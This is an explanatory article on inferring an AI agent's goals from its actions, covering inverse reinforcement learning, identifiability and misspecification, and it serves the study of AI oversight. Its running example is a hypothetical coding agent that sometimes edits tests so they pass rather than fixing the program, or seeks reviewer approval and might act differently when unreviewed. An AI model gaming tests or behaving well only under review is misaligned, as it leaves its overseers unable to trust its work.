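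| Share of actions seen | Landmark program | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS, a small model that ran on the researchers' own machine, did better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Given only 10 per cent of the actions, GPT-OSS also beat the landmark program, partly because it named more goals, almost five on average against the program's 1.3. Given all the actions, it usually named just one goal and was nearly always right. GPT-OSS took about 100 seconds per problem and the landmark program about three. GPT-5.4 took about 16 seconds and cost about two cents.

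GPT-4o did no better with the full log than with a tenth of it. When a model states a posterior directly, the answer combines its prior with its interpretation of the evidence, and here the evidence seems to have had little effect. Gelpí and colleagues got good results from the same model by asking it only for likelihoods, though on different and smaller problems.

The prompt may have made the task harder. It required the probabilities before the explanation, so a model couldn't use the explanation to work out its answer. It also didn't mention that actions might be missing, and some models treated the gaps as evidence that the sequence was impossible. The models had other faults that are more worrying for anyone who wants a posterior. All of them tended to be overconfident when they had seen few actions, and their answers depended on where a goal appeared in the list. GPT-4o's explanations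 often contradicted its own probabilities.

### A few goal parameters and billions of weights

All three simulators are substitutes for something nobody knows how to build. In a cognitive model, a handful of parameters determine how the simulated person behaves, apart from chance. The behaviour of a trained network depends on its weights w, of which a large model has billions. Most of them have little to do with its goal and serve other purposes, such as grammar or the syntax of programming languages. The likelihood of a log under goal g is an average over all the networks that might pursue g:

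p(log | g) = ∫ p(log | w) p(w | g) dw

The size of w does not by itself rule out SBI, which can average over unknowns without inferring them, as it does with the random numbers in a cognitive model. But the simulator must draw networks from p(w | g), the distribution of weights among agents with that goal, and there is no agreed way to map goals to weights. Training draws weights given a reward, but the trained agent's goal may differ from that reward. A planner replaces the weights with β and a few other numbers, and a language model uses its own weights plus an instruction. The posterior depends on which of these substitutes the observer picks.

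Brown and Young's results are somewhat encouraging because they suggest that the part of a network that matters for its goal may be quite simple. Their agents have 4.8 million weights, but eight hidden numbers were enough to predict the agents' choices well, and ten did no better. However, the researchers designed a world in which every object is defined by its colour and shape, and the hidden numbers correspond to those features. Nobody has a similar list of features for the goals of a coding agent.

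### Copying and resetting the agent

AI agents are much easier than people to study repeatedly under the same conditions. An observer with access to an agent can copy it, restore the same files and instructions, and run it again without the agent remembering the previous attempt. Brown and Young ran each of their agents 27,600 times, for a total of more than eight million runs. Human participants would get tired long before 27,600 trials and would remember earlier ones.

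Suppose the observer runs the coding agent 1,000 times on one hard task and it repairs the program 750 times. The observer then knows the repair rate to within a few percentage points, so any simulated agent that repairs the program half the time on that task is a poor match, whatever its goal. The original log records only one choice, and an investigator who arrives after the model has been withdrawn has only that log.

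More runs of this task won't separate β from the scale of the agent's values, or distinguish two goals that favour a repair here to the same degree. To tell such goals apart, the observer has to put the agent in situations where the goals lead to different actions.

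## Goals that the same behaviour fits equally well

Suppose a human reviewer checked all eight of the coding agent's hard tasks, and that reviewers approve only working programs. The agent may have wanted working programs (W) or the reviewer's approval (R). Under both goals, repairing the program has a Q value 1 unit higher than editing the test, so with β = 1 the log of six repairs and two edits has a probability of 0.011 under either goal.

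An observer who starts with equal probabilities for W, R and passing tests (T) assigns about 0.495 to W, 0.495 to R and 0.009 to T after reading the log. The observer earlier gave W a probability of 0.98 from the same log, but only because R was not on the list. The evidence against T is as strong as before, so the observer can still say that the agent probably wanted more than to pass the tests, but the log gives no reason to favour W over R.

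More reviewed tasks would not help to distinguish W from R. After 60 repairs and 20 edits, the odds of W against T would exceed 10¹⁷ to 1, but the odds of W against R would still be even, because each action is equally probable under W and R. An observer who initially thought R was nine times as probable as W would still think so after a million tasks. Statisticians would say that the goal is not identifiable from reviewed tasks, meaning that even unlimited data from them would not single it out. A user who has every program reviewed may not care which of the two goals the agent has, but the difference matters once the reviews stop.

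### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

Someone has to think of R before it can be considered, but other rivals follow from arithmetic and exist for every agent. The simplest is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no experiment on a perfect optimiser can therefore rule this reward out. The Boltzmann rule is more helpful because it implies that an indifferent agent chooses at random. A zero reward therefore gives the coding agent's log a probability of 0.0039, which is only 2.8 times lower than W's 0.011.

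A less obvious rival comes from adding a term to the reward:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 when the coding agent has a source file open and 0 otherwise. Opening the file then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward. Closing it at the next step subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. Keeping the file open subtracts 1 per step, and the discounted total is still zero however long the agent waits to close it. Anyone who read r′ would think the agent valued opening files, yet it behaves exactly like an agent that doesn't.

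This operation is called potential shaping. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are optimal, as Skalse and Abate recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It doesn't change a Boltzmann agent's behaviour either, because it lowers the Q values of all actions in a state by the same amount, Φ(s).

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much freedom remains even when the observer knows the whole policy π. Their agents receive a bonus for keeping the policy random, and so follow the version of the Boltzmann rule with the smoothed maximum. Choose any number v(s) for each state, to represent how good it is for the agent to be there. Exactly one reward function gives the states those values and also produces π:

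r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

With 100 states and four actions, the reward function contains 400 unknown numbers. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, and one number per state remains free. If v is zero everywhere, the formula describes an agent that ignores the future and likes each action to the extent that it tends to take it. Cao and colleagues trace the problem to Q, which combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows. The observer can infer differences in Q from the agent's choices, but not how much of each difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows.

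The scale of the reward is also uncertain, because doubling every Q value has the same effect as doubling β. Fixing the preference at 1 unit avoided this problem in the eight-task example.

### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which reward functions produce the same policy under three behavioural models. Under the Boltzmann rule, and for agents that receive a bonus for randomness, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if one can be turned into the other through potential shaping and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward.

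The golfer from the first example illustrates the second operation. The bold shot lands in the lake half the time, so adding 10 to the reward when it does and subtracting 10 when it clears the water leaves the expected reward unchanged. A golfer who likes hitting the ball into the lake would therefore play exactly like one who wants a low score.

If the agent is a perfect optimiser, many more reward functions fit its behaviour. The observer can assign any value to each state and then find rewards that produce those values, as long as the same actions remain best.

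If nothing about the environment changes, the ambiguity under the Boltzmann rule is harmless. The two operations that cause it don't affect how the reward function ranks policies, so the observer can tell which of any two policies better serves the agent's goal. If the agent is a perfect optimiser, the observer learns which policies are best but, except in tiny problems, not how the rest compare.

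The ambiguity becomes serious when the environment changes, because the two golfers, indistinguishable on every calm day, may then choose different shots. Suppose that on a windy day the bold shot lands in the lake nine times out of ten. For the golfer who wants a low score, its value falls from −4 to −5.6, well below the cautious shot's −3. The golfer who loves lakes gains an average of 8 on top of that, so the bold shot is worth 2.4 and is clearly the better choice.

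Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart in the new setting as their measure of distance allows. This can happen after any change, however slight, in how the world responds to actions. It can also happen after a change in the discount factor, unless actions make no difference to what happens next. This is a worst case, and a sensible observer would give a low prior probability to the idea that the golfer loves lakes, but the golfer's shots on calm days are no evidence for that judgement.

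### An irrational agent with a different goal

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, so the observer must infer both a reward function and a planner (their name for the behavioural model). They write about people, whose mistakes are often systematic, but the argument applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown.

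In the coding agent's case, editing the test is better by 1 unit under T. If β is −1, the agent tends to choose the worse option, so T predicts exactly the same choices as W does with β = 1. Observers rule out this case by assuming that β is positive, which is reasonable, but nothing in the log supports it.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can explain any policy. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. An agent with that planner might want nothing at all. Alternatively, the agent might consider only the present moment and want to do exactly what it is doing, or it might hate everything it does and always choose what it hates most. Watching the agent in new environments would not rule out any of these explanations, because the proof already assumes the observer knows the agent's whole policy, including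 what it would do in situations that have never come up.

Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out the three odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any planner and reward that explain the policy are enough to generate it, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. The three odd explanations add only a few lines to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

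A realistic account of a person will probably be longer, because it must also specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices count as mistakes, so the policy alone doesn't settle these details. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite either, because if a planner and a reward explain the policy, negating both explains it equally well and adds only about two minus signs to the description.

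The results about the odd explanations and the reversed pair are proven, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, but the claim that the realistic account is longer is a conjecture about people. It could fail for an AI agent that really did consist of a short planning program and a short goal. The true explanation would then be about as simple as the odd ones and its own reversal, so simplicity still wouldn't single it out.

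### Assumptions that could settle the matter

One objection is that program length is the wrong measure of simplicity. The realistic explanation is the shortest in some programming languages, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A measure could also penalise slow programs. The program for the explanation that the agent wants to do exactly what it does seems slow, because its planner must check every possible action against the policy. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that a small change to the planner avoids most of this work. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three odd explanations, but mixtures of them would probably still pass.

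A better reply is that people infer one another's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a sensible choice. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to infer goals. Assuming that β is positive is one example. Goal inference therefore remains possible, but any reported posterior relies on assumptions that the agent's behaviour cannot confirm.

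Researchers could try to learn the planner from data. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues learned the planner and the reward in separate steps in a 2019 study and ran into significant practical difficulties. With AI agents, researchers can at least choose the training reward, though an agent trained on a known reward doesn't always pursue it.

Looking inside the agent may also help distinguish between goals that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice may stay in because she wants his money and trusts the probabilities, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and believes his confidence means he has the better hand. Her action doesn't show which is true, but a program that estimated her chances from the cards would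 differ visibly from one that estimated them from Bob's behaviour. This method works only if the program's variables have names that describe them accurately, and a neural network's weights have no names.

### Two internal models that fit the same data

An observer who knows an agent's whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann's does, may not need to separate the goal from the planner to predict what the agent will do. A real observer has records from only some situations and needs predictions for others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how much such records can reveal about what an agent will do in new situations.

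They make the favourable assumptions that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and that the agent always takes the action that is best according to its internal model of the world. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the training environment.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types, which depend on unrecorded traits such as fitness. During training, the AI learns exactly how often each treatment works for patients with good and poor blood pressure. After training, it treats patients who also take a drug that gives them all good blood pressure. The table lists the treatments that would make each type recover.

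| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Without the drug, both models | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Poor | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Poor | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Good | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B only | A only |
| Recover with A | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
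| Recover with B | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models match the training data perfectly, and an AI with either one would prescribe B in training. When patients take the drug, an AI with the first model would still prescribe B, but an AI with the second would switch to A. The models differ only for patient types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the drug changes. No amount of training data would have shown how these patients respond when their blood pressure is good.

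Bellot and colleagues also derive a test for when the observer can rule an action out. If the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can be sure that it won't prescribe A when

P(good pressure and recovers with B) > P(good pressure and recovers with A) + P(poor pressure)

The probabilities are those without the drug. The left side is B's worst case, in which none of the patients whose blood pressure the drug changes recover. The right side is A's best case, in which all of them do. Here the two sides are 0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so A remains possible. B does too, since A's worst case is 0.2 and B's best case is 1. Among patients with naturally good blood pressure, B works for everyone and A for half. If more than two thirds of all patients were in that group and those rates stayed the same, the observer could rule A out.

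Bellot and colleagues prove that when the test fails, there are always two internal models that fit the data but favour different actions. Records from several environments narrow the range of possibilities if the agent is grounded in all of them. If the agent learns that something about blood pressure will change but not how it will change, the observer can't rule out any action.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. In the example, B's worst case is 40 percentage points below A's best. If the AI's model can be slightly wrong about the training environment (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure), this gap grows to 55 points. The AI may also have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied recovery in training, such as its own idea of health. If the observer assumes that this idea is satisfied in at least 90 per cent of recoveries, the gap could be as large as 64 points. Without such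 an assumption, the training record provides no evidence about which treatment the AI will prefer.

The coding agent is harder to predict than the medical AI if every task in its training was reviewed. The training data then include no unreviewed tasks, so on such tasks repairing could be worthless to the agent and editing could be worth as much as possible, and the observer can't rule out either action.

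### Choosing what to observe next

An observer who can change the agent's environment can infer its goals much more precisely. Amin and Singh separate the ambiguity that no experiment can remove from the ambiguity that a new environment can. The first kind includes the zero reward, the scale of the reward and any constant added to it, all of which they regard as mostly harmless. As an example of the second kind, they describe an agent that always takes a shortest path to square x in a maze. It may want only x, or it may also like square y and pass through it when y is on a shortest path. The observer can test this by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the observer learns that it values y and roughly how much.

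Their main result is a two-stage method for finding an agent's rewards when the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. In the first stage, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair, which reveals its preference. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. In the second stage, the agent chooses between staying in an ordinary state and accepting a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the ordinary state's value on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The experimenter can run this stage for all the states at once. With 1,000 states, about 27 experiments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

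The assumptions are strong. The agent must choose optimally in every environment, its reward must depend only on the state and never change, and the experimenter must see its entire policy each time. Amin and Singh call it unrealistic for an experimenter to shape the environment at will, so they also consider an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. The best method that used a single maze was still wrong by more than 5 about the reward of at least one square. Their alternative chooses each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

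Random choice makes the problem easier in one respect, because how often the agent takes each action shows how strongly it prefers that action. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in two environments is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently and the observer knows β. Observing the agent with two discount factors can also be enough. When the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policy cause large errors in the inferred reward.

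A method that starts the agent wherever its next actions are hardest to predict can fail to learn anything about its goals. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an environment with a jail that the agent can't leave. Every action there is equally good, so the agent's choices are as unpredictable as possible, and the method can keep returning to the jail for ever. The paper's own method instead chooses the starting point expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward the most, assuming a Boltzmann agent with a known β.

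Changing who an agent interacts with can narrow down its possible goals as well as changing its surroundings can. Someone who helps a colleague may enjoy the work or may care about the colleague. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove that, in their model, observing every agent in at least two sufficiently different groups can distinguish what each agent wants for itself from its concern for others.

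### A task that nobody reviews

For the coding agent, the obvious experiment is a task without a review. An agent with goal W should still tend to repair the program. An agent with goal R has no approval to gain, so its choice depends on what else it cares about. Suppose that approval is worth 2 units to it and that editing the test saves 1 unit of work. If the agent believes that a review will happen with probability q, then under R the advantage of repairing is

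2q − 1

When q is 1, this equals the 1-unit advantage under W, so reviewed tasks can't separate the two goals. The table shows what eight new tasks would add for other values of q, if W and R start out equally likely, β is 1, and the agent again repairs six times and edits twice. The last column gives roughly how many tasks it would typically take to reach odds of 99 to 1 for W, if W is true.

| Agent's probability of a review | Chance of a repair under R | Odds of W against R after eight tasks | Tasks needed for 99 to 1 |
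|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 to 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 1.06 to 1 | 1,100 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.8 to 1 | 41 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 55 to 1 | 10 |

The observer decides whether anyone reviews the task, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether the agent expects a review. If the agent has always worked under review, it may expect one this time too, and eight repairs in a row would then do almost nothing to distinguish W from R. The observer could tell the agent that nobody will look, but would have to guess whether it believes this.

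One alternative to W remains even if we observe the agent when it is certain that nobody will review its work. T with β = −1 makes the same predictions as W in unreviewed tasks too, so we can exclude it only by assuming that the agent tends to choose what it prefers.

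## How a wrong model of the agent distorts the inferred goal

The observer's behavioural model assumes more than a positive β, and its other assumptions can also be wrong. Statisticians call a model misspecified when it doesn't match the process that produced the data. A misspecified model can make the observer certain of a goal the agent doesn't have, whereas two goals that predict the same actions leave the observer undecided between them.

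Suppose the coding agent wants working programs (W) but has picked up a habit from its training text, in which many programmers switched off a failing test and moved on. It therefore edits the test in 60 per cent of hard tasks. The observer doesn't know about the habit, considers only two possible goals, W and passing tests (T), and assumes β = 1. After 100 tasks with 60 edits and 40 repairs, the odds are e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1, in favour of T, and more tasks would only make the observer more confident in the wrong goal.

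### The goal that fits least badly

Neither goal describes this agent. W predicts edits in 27 per cent of tasks and T predicts them in 73 per cent, and the posterior settles on T because 73 is closer to 60. The relevant measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's real behaviour p₀ to the behaviour p_θ that the model predicts:

KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ) = Σₓ p₀(x) log [p₀(x) / p_θ(x)]

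The divergence here is 0.24 for W and 0.04 for T, so each task adds an average of 0.2 to the log odds of T. The parameter value with the smallest divergence is called the pseudo-true parameter. If the model is correct, this is the true value and the divergence is zero. If the model is wrong, the posterior still concentrates on the pseudo-true value as data accumulate, at least under fairly mild conditions, and it looks like any other confident posterior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward implied by a wrong behavioural model is still well defined but need not be the agent's own.

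When the model of the agent is wrong, credible regions can misstate the uncertainty even about the pseudo-true value. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that, with enough data, the posterior is approximately a bell curve centred near the pseudo-true value. However, its width comes from the assumed model, while the actual error depends on how the data really vary.

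Their example is a model that assumes measurements have a variance of 1 when the variance is really σ². The pseudo-true mean equals the true mean, so the estimate still converges on the right value. But with n measurements, the model's 95 per cent region extends 1.96/√n either side of the average, when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. The region contains the true mean only 49 per cent of the time if σ is 3, and 99.99 per cent of the time if σ is ½. More data doesn't help, because the region and the error shrink at the same rate.

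Treating related observations as independent has a similar effect. In *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, Syring and Martin (2018) give an example in which a simplified model wrongly treats all pairs of measurements as independent. To make the credible regions contain the true value as often as claimed, they had to cut the weight of the data to 1.5 per cent of what the model gave it. The same problem could arise if a coding agent made a decision once and repeated it for the next three tasks. A log of 400 tasks would then contain only 100 decisions, and an observer who counted 400 would report a standard deviation half as large as it should be.

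### Eight tasks with the wrong β

The observer may also have the right goals and rule but the wrong precision. Suppose the observer assumes β = 2, but the agent has goal W and acts with β = 0.25, so the agent repairs with probability 0.56. The table shows the results over eight hard tasks, starting from even odds.

| Repairs out of eight | Observer's P(W) | How often, if β were 2 | How often, with the real β |
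|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 0.98 or more | 99.05% | 50.5% |
| Four | 0.50 | 0.85% | 25.7% |
| Three or fewer | 0.02 or less | 0.10% | 23.8% |

In about 24 per cent of logs, the observer ends up more than 95 per cent sure of the wrong goal. If the assumption about β were true, this would happen in about one log in a thousand. When the observer is confident in either goal, it is wrong nearly a third of the time. The rank and coverage tests would not have detected this problem, because they use only simulated agents with β = 2.

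Unlike the error caused by the habit, this one fades as the observer sees more tasks. W fits the agent better than T at any positive β, so W is the pseudo-true goal. The chance of being more than 95 per cent sure of T falls to about 11 per cent after 80 tasks and half a per cent after 400, but this doesn't help an observer who has seen only eight.

### What the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which errors in a behavioural model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. Under the looser of its two standards, an error is harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true reward. The stricter standard also requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

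An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule meets the looser standard if the agent takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. Many agents do this, but the one with the habit does not, because it edits more often than it repairs. The observer meets the stricter standard only if the agent follows the Boltzmann rule exactly and the observer is wrong about nothing except β. That error only rescales the inferred reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for agents that receive a bonus for randomness. An observer who assumes β is 2 when it is 0.25 would infer preferences one eighth as strong as the real ones, in the same order. An observer who assumes perfect optimisation fails even the looser standard if that assumption is wrong in any way.

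None of the usual models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the assumed environment, and the shaping terms from the previous section show why. Suppose that the agent's discount factor is 0.9, and that it gains 900 for opening a source file and loses 1,000 for closing it at the next step. After discounting, the gain and loss cancel, so the agent is indifferent to opening files. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 calculates the discounted loss as 910. To explain the indifference, the observer must infer a gain of 910 for opening a file, which is 10 too high. If the agent's preference for repairing over editing is worth only 1 unit, the inferred reward describes an agent that would rather open and close files than fix programs.

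Errors about the environment distort the inferred goal in the same way, because some rewards cancel out only if each outcome has the right probability. The observer has to model the environment as the agent believes it to be, but Bellot and colleagues point out that observers are uncertain about an AI's internal model of the world.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the errors in the inferred reward can be. Its scale runs from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite orders. An arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or environment can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, and an arbitrarily small change in the agent's policy can lead to an error of almost 1.

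A faint preference is enough to produce the last result. If the coding agent prefers repairing by only 0.02 units, then with β = 1 it repairs 50.5 per cent of the time. If some quirk lowers that figure to 49.5 per cent, the observer infers the opposite preference. Considering only large rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward function can consist mostly of shaping terms that don't affect the agent's choices.

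Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, and that people should use inferred rewards cautiously. These errors are worst cases over all possible reward functions. A prior that gives almost no probability to a reward of 900 for opening a file would rule out many of them, as the paper acknowledges, provided it doesn't also rule out the true reward.

### When the error stays in proportion

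*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, though it also starts with a negative result. When actions vary continuously, then for any set of observed actions there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. However, this demonstrator is contrived, because it differs from the model only at the observed actions.

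To exclude such cases, they assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, once a change in the reward has made an action less attractive, more of the same change can't make it attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

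average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of KL(π* ‖ π̃)

where θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true one, and the divergence compares the real policy π* with the assumed policy π̃ in the situations the demonstrator encounters. Improving the behavioural model therefore lowers the ceiling on the error in the reward.

They also bound the divergence for people who discount the future too heavily or misjudge how the world works. In both cases, the bound grows in proportion to the person's error, but it can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of 8.9, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

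The experiments are more reassuring than the bound. When simulated demonstrators in small grids departed only slightly from the model, by being short-sighted or overestimating their control over where they moved, the errors in the inferred reward were small. Hong and colleagues then collected demonstrations from ten people playing a game in which they landed a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play therefore misjudged where the pad was, but the error shrank steadily as the researchers blended more of the players' real policy into the assumed one.

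The two groups disagree partly about how to measure an error. In the example of the faint preference, the inferred value moves from +0.02 to −0.02, which is a tiny error by Hong and colleagues' measure and the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's. The error is tolerable if we want to know how much the agent would give up for a working program, but not if we want to know which of two goals it has. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits best, which rules out the ambiguities of the previous section, and their experiments infer just one number, such as the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has established when the concavity condition holds. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem where it fails, and they warn against relying on the bound without checking.

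Identifying the right kind of bias in an agent may matter more than getting its strength right. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that an observer who assumed Boltzmann noise did very badly. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better. For a short-sighted person, assuming even the wrong form of short-sightedness worked better than assuming Boltzmann noise.

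### Errors that models of people leave out

Skalse and Abate doubt that any behavioural model of people will ever be entirely free of misspecification. Researchers who study people can at least draw on decades of experiments showing which mistakes people commonly make. AI agents have a shorter record, and there are good reasons to expect them to make different mistakes.

A language model is first trained to predict text, so it can reproduce what people usually write in a situation even when this doesn't serve its goal. The habit of switching off tests is a hypothetical example. Like the walker's habit of going through the park, it isn't random, so with a lower β the observer still infers the wrong goal, only more slowly.

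A language model's choices can also depend on how the user words the request. Suppose the coding agent repairs 90 per cent of programs when the user writes "fix the bug" and 30 per cent when the user writes "get the tests passing", and both requests are equally common. If the wording varied from task to task, an observer who assumed β = 1 would be more than 95 per cent sure of T after 5 per cent of eight-task logs. But a user often gives one instruction for a whole batch of tasks. If each log contains only one wording, the share of such logs rises to 28 per cent, although the agent's average repair rate is the same, because a single draw of the wording affects all eight tasks.

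The Boltzmann rule also implies that serious mistakes are rare. That is often reasonable for people, who tend to take more care when more is at stake. But an AI agent may do difficult work well and then delete the wrong folder because it misread a file path. If the deletion lowers the score by 10 units under W and by nothing under some rival goal, then with β = 1 it can multiply the odds against W by as much as e¹⁰, or about 22,000. But if the agent makes this mistake in one task in a hundred whatever its goal, the deletion should multiply those odds by at most 100.

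### Agents that are still learning

If an agent is still learning, the assumption that one policy produced the whole log is false, even if the agent's goal never changes. Suppose that the coding agent edits the test in its first four tasks and repairs the program in the next four. If we assume a fixed β, the edits and repairs cancel and the odds stay even. But if the agent chose at random while it got to know the code, and then acted with β = 2, the first four tasks are no evidence about its goal and the last four favour W by 2,981 to 1.

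In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from an agent that is still learning, with as few assumptions as possible. They first assume only that the agent has "no regret", meaning its average shortfall from always making the best choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that it is whatever the agent did last. The total loss from these guesses is at most slightly more than the agent's own. But no method is guaranteed to find how much better the best action is, or how the other actions compare. For example, an agent that settles quickly on repairing programs gives little evidence of what it would do if repairs became more expensive.

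The observer can recover the rewards themselves if the agent follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β and its reward estimates converge on the true values. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then do this by matching the agent's overall action frequencies, once the total of the rewards is fixed. In Hong and colleagues' spacecraft game, too, errors in the inferred position of the pad were smaller when the demonstrators had trained for longer.

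Learning can even help the observer, because the way a policy changes depends on what the agent found rewarding. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, assume that after each action the agent adjusts its policy in proportion to the reward it received. If the agent becomes more likely to repeat an action, the reward must have been positive. The observer can't see the policy, so the method estimates it from groups of neighbouring runs. A larger group gives a less noisy estimate but mixes more versions of the policy. The method recovered rewards in simple navigation tasks. It requires the observer to know the agent's learning rule and rate and to have records from training, which an outside observer of a commercial coding agent would rarely have.

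### Doing a task and showing it

An agent may also choose its actions partly for their effect on whoever is watching. Ho and colleagues, whose experiment with three goal squares showed that people take clearer routes for a partner, write the difference as a formula. Someone who is only doing the task follows the Boltzmann rule. Someone who is showing it chooses a route j, given the reward R, with probability

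P_show(j | R) ∝ P_obs(R | j)^α

Here P_obs(R | j) is the posterior of an observer who assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task, and α sets how strongly the demonstrator tries to influence that posterior.

In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid in which some colours of tile were safe and others lost them points. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who knew that somebody would learn from their route wandered over several safe colours and sometimes looped, which was inefficient but informative. A standard algorithm learned the rewards better from these routes than from the efficient ones, even though it assumed that people were only doing the task.

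Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is only doing the task, or the reverse. In their example, a robot must learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who isn't teaching takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person isn't teaching, it infers a one-third probability that the grass is allowed. If it assumes the person is teaching, it concludes that the grass is forbidden, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person wasn't teaching.

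Milli and Dragan prove that when the person and the robot want the same outcome, the ordinary reading, which assumes the person is not teaching, is safer. If the robot uses this reading, a person who starts to teach can only improve the result, whereas a robot that wrongly assumes teaching can only make it worse. On data from the coloured-tile experiment, the ordinary reading did slightly better even for people who were trying to teach, though the difference could have been chance. This was surprising, because the teaching model had been fitted to these people and predicted their behaviour fairly well. Milli and Dragan suggest that people differ in how much they teach. They also show that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring goals. It may predict most actions well but misjudge the few that distinguish one goal from another.

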